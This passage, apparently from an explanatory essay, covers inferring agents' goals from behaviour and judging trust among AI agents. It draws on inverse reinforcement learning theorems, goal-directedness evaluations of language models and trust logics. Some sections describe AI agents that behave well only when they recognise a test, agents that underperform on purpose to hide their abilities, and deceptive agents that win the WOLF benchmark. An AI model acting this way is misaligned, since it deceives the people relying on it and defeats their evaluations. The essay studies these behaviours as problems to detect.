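| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does. |
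| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | It wants to avoid exactly what it does, and fails every time. |

Reversing both the planner p and the reward function R in any explanation leaves the policy unchanged. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. An agent that skilfully saves the traveller money therefore behaves just like one that tries to waste it but gets every decision backwards.

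In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, the same move fits two opposite goals, both fairly natural. Alice has a full house of kings and tens and must call or fold. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning hand. An onlooker could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she would then do what serves her goal.

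Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward does not change what an agent prefers, so an observer does not need to know the scale. Two reward functions may also lead to the same optimal behaviour in one environment, but an observer can often tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. This method cannot remove the ambiguity about the planner, because an unknown planner may work differently in each environment.

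### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists regularly face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The trivial explanations look contrived, so a preference for simplicity might seem to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the trivial explanations are among the simplest of all:

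1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the policy can produce the policy by applying one to the other. So a program for the policy needs to be at most slightly longer than a program for any explanation that fits.
2. Each trivial explanation consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for following the policy".
3. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the trivial ones.

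The argument depends on which programming language the explanations are written in. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign take only a short instruction, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

It also leaves open whether the true explanation is just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, partly because a true account of a person would have to include the exact size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people have failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality.

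These reasons show that the true explanation is complicated, but they don't quite show that it is more complicated than the trivial ones. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by combining a person's real goals with their real biases. The true explanation would then be the simplest, and the trivial ones slightly longer.

The problem of reversed signs would remain, though. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so an explanation and its reverse are almost equally simple. A strict rule could still favour the shorter one. In a common version of the rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024. But which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language, and a program that minimises a penalty is no longer than one that maximises a reward. A trustor should not use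 program length to decide whether an agent is for her or against her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone fails because each trivial explanation has one part that is extremely simple. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three trivial explanations, but not a mixture that treats the agent as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

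### Unable or unwilling

When an agent performs badly, a trustor can blame its planner, which means that it is unable to do better, or its reward function, which means that it is unwilling. Suppose that the cheap flight saves the traveller $200, while the expensive one earns the agent's owner a $50 commission. The agent picks the cheap flight 73% of the time. With values in hundreds of dollars, at least two explanations fit:

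- The agent is loyal but clumsy. It cares only about price, and b is 0.5. The cheap flight is better by 2, and 0.5 × 2 = 1.
- The agent is skilful but partly disloyal. It treats each dollar of commission as worth three of the traveller's dollars, and b is 2. The cheap flight is better by only $200 − $150 = $50, or 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1.

In both cases, the chance of picking the cheap flight is e/(1 + e), or 73%. The traveller could try to find out which explanation is true by watching what happens when the commission changes.

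| Commission on the expensive flight | Loyal but clumsy agent picks the cheap flight | Skilful but partly disloyal agent picks the cheap flight |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 73% | 98% |
| $50 | 73% | 73% |
| $100 | 73% | 12% |

The test works only if clumsiness doesn't depend on the commission. But perhaps the airlines that pay the highest commissions also have the most misleading websites, which disguise expensive fares as cheap ones. A loyal agent that is easily misled could then produce the numbers in the last column. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some planner of this kind always exists. The traveller can't judge from the agent's choices whether such a planner is plausible, so she has to look at the websites.

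People who test language models face the same difficulty. They can compare a model's actions with the best possible ones to check whether it is pursuing a goal, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model pursuing the goal may still fail consistently because it lacks the ability.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

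Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a roughly correct behavioural model does not guarantee roughly correct inferred goals. Ruling out implausible planners may therefore not be enough to infer an agent's goals reliably.

One way to measure the distance between two reward functions is by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an observer whose inferred reward function is 0.5 away from the agent's true one has learned hardly anything about it.

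Let f be the observer's behavioural model and g the way the agent really turns rewards into a policy. Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust to misspecification with g" if it meets four conditions:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are different.

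The first condition is the most important. It means that if the agent's true reward function is R₂ and the observer infers R₁, her error is at most ε.

One of their theorems concerns the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much an agent values later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 on the next step is worth 90 now. The theorem also uses potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps:

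R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. An agent with discount rate γ ranks policies in the same order before and after the change.

Let f_γ be a behavioural model, defined for all reward functions, that gives the same policy for any two reward functions that differ by potential shaping with γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5. The theorem holds for every discount rate used to measure the distance, and in every environment where, in at least one state, the agent's action affects which state comes next.

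The standard behavioural models all meet the theorem's condition, and the theorem applies however close together the two discount rates are. Skalse and Abate explain why with an agent that can go straight to its destination or make a stop on the way. Suppose that the observer is considering these two reward functions:

| | Start to destination | Start to stop | Stop to destination |
|---|---|---|---|
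| R₁ | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| R₂ | 8 | 900 | −995 |

She assumes a discount rate of 0.90. The route with a stop is then worth 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 under R₁ and 900 − 0.90 × 995 = 4.5 under R₂. Both are less than 8, so when she sees the agent go straight there, she can't tell which reward function it has.

The agent's discount rate is actually 0.89. The route with a stop is worth 4.45 under R₁, but it is worth 900 − 0.89 × 995 = 14.45 under R₂. The agent must have R₁, because with R₂ it would have stopped. An observer who settles on R₂ has picked a reward function that would make this agent do the opposite of what she saw.

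R₂ is a peculiar reward function, with a huge reward followed by an even bigger penalty. But the theorem is about the worst case, so one such pair is enough to break the guarantee. If the observer knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, shifting reward between the two steps in this way could raise the value of stopping by only about 0.11, too little to change the agent's choice. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the observer doesn't exclude the true one.

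They prove a similar theorem about mistakes about what actions lead to. Suppose the observer thinks a floor is slippery, so that an agent trying to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. A second gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. On a slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both functions. If the floor is actually dry, the agent goes straight right and earns 1 under the first function but −1 under the second.

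Small errors in the observed behaviour can also make it hard to tell goals apart. An agent that barely prefers A and an agent that barely prefers B both move almost at random, so a slight measurement error is enough to mistake one for the other, even though they want opposite things. Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even if every reward function has the same overall size.

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy can assume the wrong value of b and still infer a reward function that ranks policies correctly, as long as the true and assumed values are both positive, because doubling b and halving every reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In the corridor, the size of b affected how much she could learn from three steps, but getting its sign wrong was the more serious error.

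### How much the worst case matters

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer with unlimited data can still fail to infer an agent's goals if the observer's behavioural model is wrong.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that a tiny, deliberately constructed bias could cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they prove that, under certain assumptions, this error is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. When those assumptions hold, a better model of how people behave reliably leads to better inferences about what they want. They checked their results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

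Skalse and Abate have two main objections to Hong and Bhatia's work. Hong and Bhatia measure error by the numerical difference between reward functions, so a reward function with tiny values and its exact opposite count as close. They also assume strong log-concavity, a technical condition, without establishing whether it usually holds.

Experiments suggest that errors of this kind also occur outside contrived cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew what kind of irrationality an agent had with observers who assumed the usual random errors. The wrong assumption caused far more error than the irrationality itself. In one example, an agent that could see only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward at the bottom of a grid because it couldn't see the one at the top. An observer who assumed random errors concluded that the reward at the top could not be much better. *Partial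 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

Which of these findings matters most depends on the trustor's situation. A trustor who wants to understand an ordinary colleague can expect a better model of human behaviour to help, and she has little reason to fear the rare reward function that would mislead her completely. That worst case matters more when the trustee's owner would profit from her mistake, because the owner may look for behaviour that she would misread.

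### A known goal and an unpredictable choice

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its choice in a new situation, because she doesn't know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) demonstrates this with an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It is competent in the sense that it has learned exactly how often each treatment works for the patients it has seen.

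Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1 in this simplified example. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient belongs to.

| Type | Natural blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

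Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models the AI might have, each a set of beliefs about what causes what. Both fit the original data perfectly, but they predict different results once everyone takes the second drug.

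| Type | Model 1: treatment 0 | Model 1: treatment 1 | Model 2: treatment 0 | Model 2: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who recover | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With Model 1, the AI will choose treatment 1, because it expects 80% of patients to recover, compared with 20% under treatment 0. With Model 2, it will choose treatment 0, because it expects 80% to recover, compared with 40% under treatment 1. The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but differ for the other three types, which nobody has seen with a blood pressure of 1.

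The observer knows the AI's goal here, and neither disloyalty nor clumsiness gets in the way. She still can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when she could. In this simple setting, she can calculate the highest and lowest success rates that the AI could expect from each treatment:

- The lowest is the share of all patients who were seen to have a blood pressure of 1 and to recover with that treatment.
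- The highest is that share plus everyone whose blood pressure was not 1, since the AI might believe that all of them would recover.

The AI could expect between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 from treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 from treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues proved that the observer can rule out an action if and only if the most the AI could expect from it is less than the least the AI could expect from some other action. These ranges overlap, so she can't rule out either treatment.

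Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients had a blood pressure of 1. Of those given treatment 1, 80% had that blood pressure and recovered, compared with only 20% of those given treatment 0. The AI must expect at least 0.8 from treatment 1 and at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 from treatment 0, so the observer can be sure it won't choose treatment 0. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, she can rule one out only if more than half of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the drug will produce.

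Bellot and colleagues also show that if the AI has learned the effects of its actions in other environments as well, the ranges become narrower and the observer may be able to rule out more actions. But if she knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, she can't rule out any action, however much behaviour she has seen.

She can predict even less if she is unsure of the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues summarise what she knows by the smallest advantage the AI could assign to one treatment over the other. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, this is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, and she knows only that it counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy, the figure falls to −0.64. If she knows nothing about how its goal relates to recovery, the figure falls to −1, the lowest possible value, so she learns nothing from the AI's behaviour.

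They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether an AI intends to be fair, because any behaviour is consistent with that intention. They define an AI as intending to be fair if it believes that a patient's result would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group.

### What shared assumptions can recover

People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, although Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

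If the observer in the corridor assumes only that b is above 0, each step toward A is evidence that the agent wants A. She can then infer the direction of the agent's preference, but not how strong it is or how skilful the agent is.

But people don't always agree, and agreement doesn't show that they are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. People may also be wrong to apply the assumptions they make about each other to a program that works nothing like a person.

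An observer could instead try to learn the planner from cases where she already knows the goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists and computer scientists handle a related problem, in which an agent's rewards and beliefs are both unknown. Researchers can recover a player's beliefs more easily when they can treat the reward as known, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. If they instead assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, its rewards become easier to recover. The traveller could similarly estimate a booking agent's skill by first testing it where no airline pays commission. She would have to assume that the agent has no other reason to choose badly in the test, and that its skill stays the same when commission returns.

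According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried to learn both the planner and the reward function from data, in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

### What varied environments can recover

An observer who already knows an agent's planner can learn a great deal about the agent's goals by watching it in different situations, but one environment is rarely enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even perfect data from an agent with a known planner determines the reward function only up to a potential Φ, as in potential shaping.

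Behaviour alone does not determine an agent's reward function, partly because the function contains more numbers than behaviour provides. Suppose there are ten states with three possible actions in each. The probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to 1, so the agent's behaviour gives the observer 20 independent numbers, but the reward function contains 30, one for each action in each state. The observer needs ten more facts, which can come from assumptions or from other environments. Without them, the observer's uncertainty about the reward function doesn't affect predictions in the original environment, but it can in a new one, where the same actions lead to different states.

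Other agents can provide the variety. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers three agents that play a two-player game in pairs. An observer who watches all three pairings can reject any reward function that explains an agent's behaviour with one partner but not with the other. If the pairings are different enough, she can determine the agent's reward function up to a constant in each state. This assumes she knows how the agents choose their actions and how much each cares about the others' rewards.

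Variety in environments can also reveal an agent's beliefs, as when Bellot and colleagues' AI has learned about several environments. But it can't separate the agent's goals from its abilities unless the observer assumes that the planner stays the same, or at least changes predictably.

### What incentives for full effort can recover

A trustor who suspects that an agent isn't trying can offer it more for success. If the traveller promises a bonus for finding the cheapest flight and the agent's success rate jumps from 60% to 95%, she learns that it could already have done better, unless it needed the bonus to pay for better tools. If its success rate stays at 60%, she learns much less, because the agent may be unable to do better, the bonus may be smaller than the commission, or the agent may not want money.

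Offering an agent an incentive can show that it has an ability, but not that it lacks one. It also reveals little about how the agent will behave without the incentive. If an agent finds the cheapest flight only when it gets a bonus, it is able to find that flight, and the traveller has good reason to keep paying the bonus.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability without changing the incentives. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The researchers gave language models tasks that combine several skills, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan. They estimated each model's capabilities from smaller subtasks, then checked whether it made full use of them in the complete task. Most models did not, especially when gathering information.

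Suppose an agent succeeds at each of three subtasks 90% of the time. If the complete task requires nothing else and failures are independent, the agent should succeed 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, its measured abilities don't explain the gap. Lack of effort might explain it, but so might a lack of skill at combining the subtasks.

The method works best when an agent tries hard on the subtasks and less hard on the complete task. An agent that holds back equally on both will seem less able than it is, and its performance on the complete task will look like its best effort. An agent has a reason to fail the subtasks too if it wants to avoid difficult work or if its owner wants to hide what it can do.

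## What changes when agents differ in design and come and go

A traveller who uses the same booking agent for years can gradually work out whether it fails because it lacks skill or because it is pursuing a commission. In an open system, the agent may leave before she has worked this out, and its replacement may pursue the same goals through different actions. The replacement may also know that she is watching and change its behaviour as a result.

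### Reading an agent with a different design

People have an advantage in understanding each other because they share much the same design. They can guess why a colleague left a meeting early by considering what would make them do the same.

Language models seem to have a similar advantage in predicting themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions. They also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's answers, using a record of them. Llama predicted itself better, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. Both models are now old, and the advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Still, an agent that meets a stranger in an open market usually has to predict a different model, as GPT-4o did.

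An observer also picks up expectations from the agents it has learned from. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this with ToMnet, their network for predicting simulated agents. Each agent had its own fixed odds of making each of five moves. In some populations nearly every agent strongly favoured one move, and in others most agents spread their choices more evenly. If an ideal observer knows the population and sees an agent make a move once, the chance that it makes the same move next time is:

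(α + 1) / (5α + 1)

Here α is low for populations of predictable agents and high for populations of erratic ones. ToMnet's predictions were close to ideal for the population it had trained on, so it misjudged agents from other populations. An observer used to predictable agents (α = 0.01) would be 96% sure that an erratic one (α = 3) was about to repeat itself, when the true chance was 25%. Training on both kinds of agent largely solved the problem, but the designers had to know in advance that both kinds existed.

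Research on *ad hoc teamwork* studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a strategy first. A common test is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested agents that scored about 24 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with. When agents from separate runs of the same training method played together, their average score fell to about 2.5.

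All these agents were skilful and wanted the same thing, but each training run had produced its own conventions about what a hint meant. A player who judged a new partner by its moves might have wrongly thought it incompetent or even hostile. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the lost points by training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. Their method works best when every player has trained that way, which nobody can require in an open system.

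Language-model agents have similar trouble even when one organisation runs them all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cemri and colleagues in which poor coordination between agents caused about one in three failures. Cemri and colleagues think the underlying problem is that agents fail to model what their peers know, need or are about to do.

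In an example from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent but doesn't mention the departure airport or travel class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Someone who saw only the ticket might suspect that the agent was working for the airline. If the chatbot had used a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would have noticed the empty fields and asked.

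Forms help less when the agents belong to different companies, because a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to each. If the seller reads the deadline as the day it must send the goods, and the buyer reads it as the day the goods must arrive, the buyer may think the seller broke its word.

Agents with similar designs can share the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A traveller's agent that runs on the same model as a sales agent may predict the sales agent well but still miss its mistakes.

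### Too little time to learn

Observers who start from different assumptions usually come to agree once they have enough evidence, provided they interpret it in the same way. Suppose two travellers use the same booking agent. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it is loyal, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. A loyal agent is 1.5 times as likely as a disloyal one to make a good booking.

| Good bookings seen | Trusting traveller | Suspicious traveller |
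|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 93% | 46% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 99.9% |

After three bookings, one traveller would hand over her card and the other probably would not, because they started with different assumptions. If the agent leaves then, neither will find out who was right.

Records of past dealings also become useless when the agents they describe leave. Suppose a buyer tries one seller per round in a market of 100, and each seller has a 1% chance of leaving in any round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the buyer's records will describe sellers that have left. Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Categories for Trusting Strangers*, conclude that agents in open societies often have too little direct experience to base trust on it.

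### Agents that model their observers

In the corridor and the maze, the agents behaved as if nobody was watching. But an agent that wants a traveller's business has a reason to consider how she will interpret its choices.

Suppose the traveller thinks an agent is equally likely to be loyal or greedy, and tests it with a booking where the expensive flight pays commission. A loyal agent picks the cheap flight 99% of the time and a greedy one picks it 20% of the time. If the agent passes, her confidence in its loyalty rises from 50% to 83%. But if a greedy agent can recognise nine out of ten tests and behaves like a loyal one when it does, it will pass 91% of the time, and a pass will raise her confidence only to 52%.

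To allow for this, she needs a model of the agent that includes the agent's model of her. Such models can be nested without limit:

1. The agent wants commission.
2. The traveller thinks that the agent wants commission.
3. The agent thinks that the traveller suspects this, so it recommends cheap flights whenever she is likely to compare prices.
4. The traveller expects it to do this, so she gives little weight to good advice that she could easily have checked.

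Each level multiplies the work. If she considers ten possible models of the agent, each containing ten models of her, each containing ten more models of the agent, she has 1,000 combinations. Six levels would give a million. For each combination, she also has to work out what an agent with those beliefs would do.

Programs that use nested models therefore stop at a fixed depth, which may be enough for predicting people. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) found that an average of about 1.5 steps of such reasoning fitted people's choices in many games. But software can reason further than people do, and an agent that reasons one step further than the traveller expects can choose behaviour that she will misread.

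There is some evidence that language models are bad at spotting opponents of this kind. Reid and colleagues describe the WOLF benchmark, based on the party game Werewolf, in which a group tries to identify the hidden enemies among its members. The deceiving agents won 70% of the games, though the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another study they cite, a single persuasive adversary in a debate between agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These results concern arguments more than actions, and they don't show whether the honest agents misjudged the deceiver's goals or were too willing to agree. Reid and colleagues conclude that agents among strangers can't tell poor coordination from hostility.

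### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that two perfectly rational agents who meet often enough will eventually learn to predict each other, if each starts with beliefs that don't rule out what the other actually does. Later results show how hard it can be to satisfy that condition.

John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) concerns the set of strategies that each player considers possible for the other. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ann assumes that Ben chooses heads with some fixed probability in every round, her best plan is to count his past choices and choose the more common one. But if Ben reasons the same way, he is counting too, so he isn't using a fixed probability, and each player's best plan is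 one that the other didn't consider.

Ann could add players who count to her set. Her best reply may then be a more complicated plan, which Ben in turn has not considered. Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, every set that meets certain conditions of variety and consistency has this problem. If the players' beliefs let them learn to predict every strategy in the set, their own best replies fall outside it.

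Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, went further and assumed that players don't know each other's payoffs exactly. Say Ann wins $1.10 for matching on heads and $1 for matching on tails. If she thinks only about the current round, she is indifferent between heads and tails only when she puts the chance that Ben plays heads at exactly 10/21. At any other estimate, one choice is better and she makes it with certainty.

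Suppose both players predict well. If Ann is certain to choose heads, Ben predicts this and chooses tails. But Ann would predict his choice and choose tails herself, so at least one of them must be predicting badly. Both can predict well only if each mixes heads and tails in exactly the proportion that leaves the other indifferent. Each player's proportion depends on the other's payoffs, and neither knows the other's payoffs. Foster and Young proved that in games of this kind, rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use.

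Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict in which each player gains by being unpredictable, whereas a seller that wants repeat business usually gains by being predictable, and a traveller doesn't need to predict everything it does. The results matter most when a trustee profits directly from the trustor's wrong guess, as in fraud, or when a seller tries to learn which purchases a buyer will check. More observation may not help in these cases, because each player changes its behaviour in response to what the other has learned.

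### Competence and disposition in an investment game

A trustee may also base its choice on what it believes about the trustor. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents a logic for such cases. It builds on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and adds probabilities, which Herzig and colleagues' logic lacked. One operator measures competence trust and another measures disposition trust.

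The main example is a game in which Alice starts with $10 and Bob with $5. Alice can keep her money or invest it with Bob, who turns the combined $15 into $40. He can then split the $40 equally, $20 each, or keep it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep the $40, so Alice shouldn't invest.

Huang and colleagues give each player goals that the other can't see. Bob is either an "investor", who wants good long-term relationships, or an "opportunist", who wants a quick profit. Alice is either "active", with a 90% chance of investing, or "passive", with a 30% chance. An opportunist always keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active.

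Bob initially thinks there is a two in three chance that Alice is active. When she invests, he revises this to:

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7, or about 86%

That is above 70%, so an investor shares. If Bob had started with a one in three chance, her investment would have raised it only to 60%, and he would have kept the money. Alice would then have been wrong to trust him even if she had known he was an investor, because he was wrong about *her*.

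To calculate Alice's trust, the logic takes every history that fits what she has seen, weights each by how likely she thinks it is, and adds the results:

competence trust = sum of (belief in history × *highest* chance of success under any intention Bob could adopt)

disposition trust = sum of (belief in history × *lowest* chance of success under any intention Bob might actually adopt)

Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. Both types are able to share, so her competence trust is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Only an investor would choose to share, so her disposition trust is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

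Her own estimate of the probability that Bob will share is lower still. She doesn't know his rule, and thinks that even an investor shares only three times in four, so her estimate is ½ × ¾ = 3/8. The difference could affect her decision, because investing would return $10 on average at a probability of ½, the same as keeping her money, but only $7.50 at 3/8.

Disposition trust is higher here because the operator uses Bob's actual rule, which Alice cannot see. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an alternative that uses her expectations instead, which would give 3/8. The original operator also takes the lowest chance, so if an investor shared 99% of the time and kept the money 1% of the time, it would give Alice a disposition trust of 0, the same as if he never shared. The alternative avoids this odd result.

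### Why no program can answer every question about trust

Huang and colleagues wanted a program that would take a finite description of some agents and a claim about trust, such as "Alice's trust in Bob will at some point reach 0.9", and report whether the claim is true. They proved that this problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case.

The problem is undecidable even though the program would have a complete list of each agent's possible goals and intentions, the rules for changing them, and the odds that each agent assigns to the others' changes. It remains undecidable for claims about just one agent's beliefs, and even if no agent's goals or intentions depend on what it believes.

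The proof uses *probabilistic automata*, simple machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between a finite number of states, with odds that depend on each symbol. Mathematicians have shown that no program can always determine whether some string gives such a machine at least a certain chance of ending in an accepting state. Huang and colleagues construct systems of agents that imitate these machines, so a program that could always answer questions about the agents' beliefs could also solve this problem.

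Even when the number of states is finite, an observer can have infinitely many possible degrees of belief. Each new observation can leave her with a degree of belief she has never had before, so a program that searches for the moment when her trust reaches 0.9 may run forever if that moment never comes.

Many useful questions are still answerable. For example, calculating Alice's trust after a single investment took one line of arithmetic. Huang and colleagues identify three groups of questions that a program can always answer.

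| Question | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What will be true within a fixed number of steps? | A fixed limit on beliefs about beliefs | At most exponential time |
| What will happen in the long run? | One agent's beliefs only, with none about other beliefs; goals and intentions don't depend on beliefs; her trust depends only on which states she thinks possible, not on their exact odds | A moderate amount of memory, but possibly exponential time |
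| Once something is true, how likely is she to become certain of it eventually? | It must stay true, and must not itself concern beliefs or trust | Polynomial time, which is usually manageable |

They regard the group in the first row as the most practical basis for software. With it, a traveller could ask how much she will trust an agent after three more bookings. But the exponential running time is still a serious limit. If each booking can turn out in ten ways, three bookings have 1,000 possible histories and twelve have a trillion. In an open system, someone would also have to describe each newcomer's possible goals and rules before the program could start.

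### A library of agent types

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods that prepare an agent to meet strangers by giving it a library of types. Each type is a complete guess about how another agent behaves, including its goals and how it pursues them. The observing agent uses Bayes' rule to work out which types fit a newcomer's actions, then chooses its best response to the likely ones. The observer can use the library from the first encounter, and it doesn't have to separate goals from planning because each type combines the two.

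The library needs to include a type close to the agent's real behaviour. Suppose the traveller has two types in mind, a loyal agent that picks the cheap flight 95% of the time and a greedy one that picks it 20% of the time. She meets an agent that is loyal but clumsy, and it picks the cheap flight on 12 of 20 bookings. If she thought both types equally likely at first, she now puts the odds that it is greedy at about 33 to 1. The loyal type almost never makes eight mistakes in 20 bookings, so the greedy type fits better, though it also fits badly. More bookings like these would strengthen her mistaken belief that the agent is greedy.

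If she adds a clumsy but loyal type that picks the cheap flight 60% of the time, the odds favor it over the greedy type by about 2,000 to 1. She can also discover that her library is missing a type without knowing which one. The probability that a greedy agent would pick the cheap flight 12 or more times out of 20 is only about 1 in 10,000, so she should doubt her library rather than just choose the best type in it. This check needs a fair number of observations, which short encounters may not provide.

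Someone also has to build the library of types. PLASTIC, an ad hoc teamwork system, learns types from past teammates and reuses them with new ones. This works to the extent that new teammates resemble past ones. An agent whose owner can read the library may deliberately imitate a trusted type.

### Guessing hidden traits from visible signs

People often trust strangers because of the group they belong to. A passenger gets on a bus without knowing anything about the driver, because she knows what bus drivers do. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, gave software agents this habit. They call the hidden traits that determine how an agent performs *krypta* and the visible signs of those traits *manifesta*, terms introduced by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta.

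In the simulation, each trustor chooses one of 100 doctors for a medical task in each of 200 rounds. Every doctor has a speciality, such as dentistry or surgery, and a temperament, such as careful or distracted. The trustor can see both and knows roughly which skills and dispositions go with them. For example, she knows that careful doctors score 90 to 100 for attention and distracted ones 20 to 40, but not where a particular doctor falls within the range.

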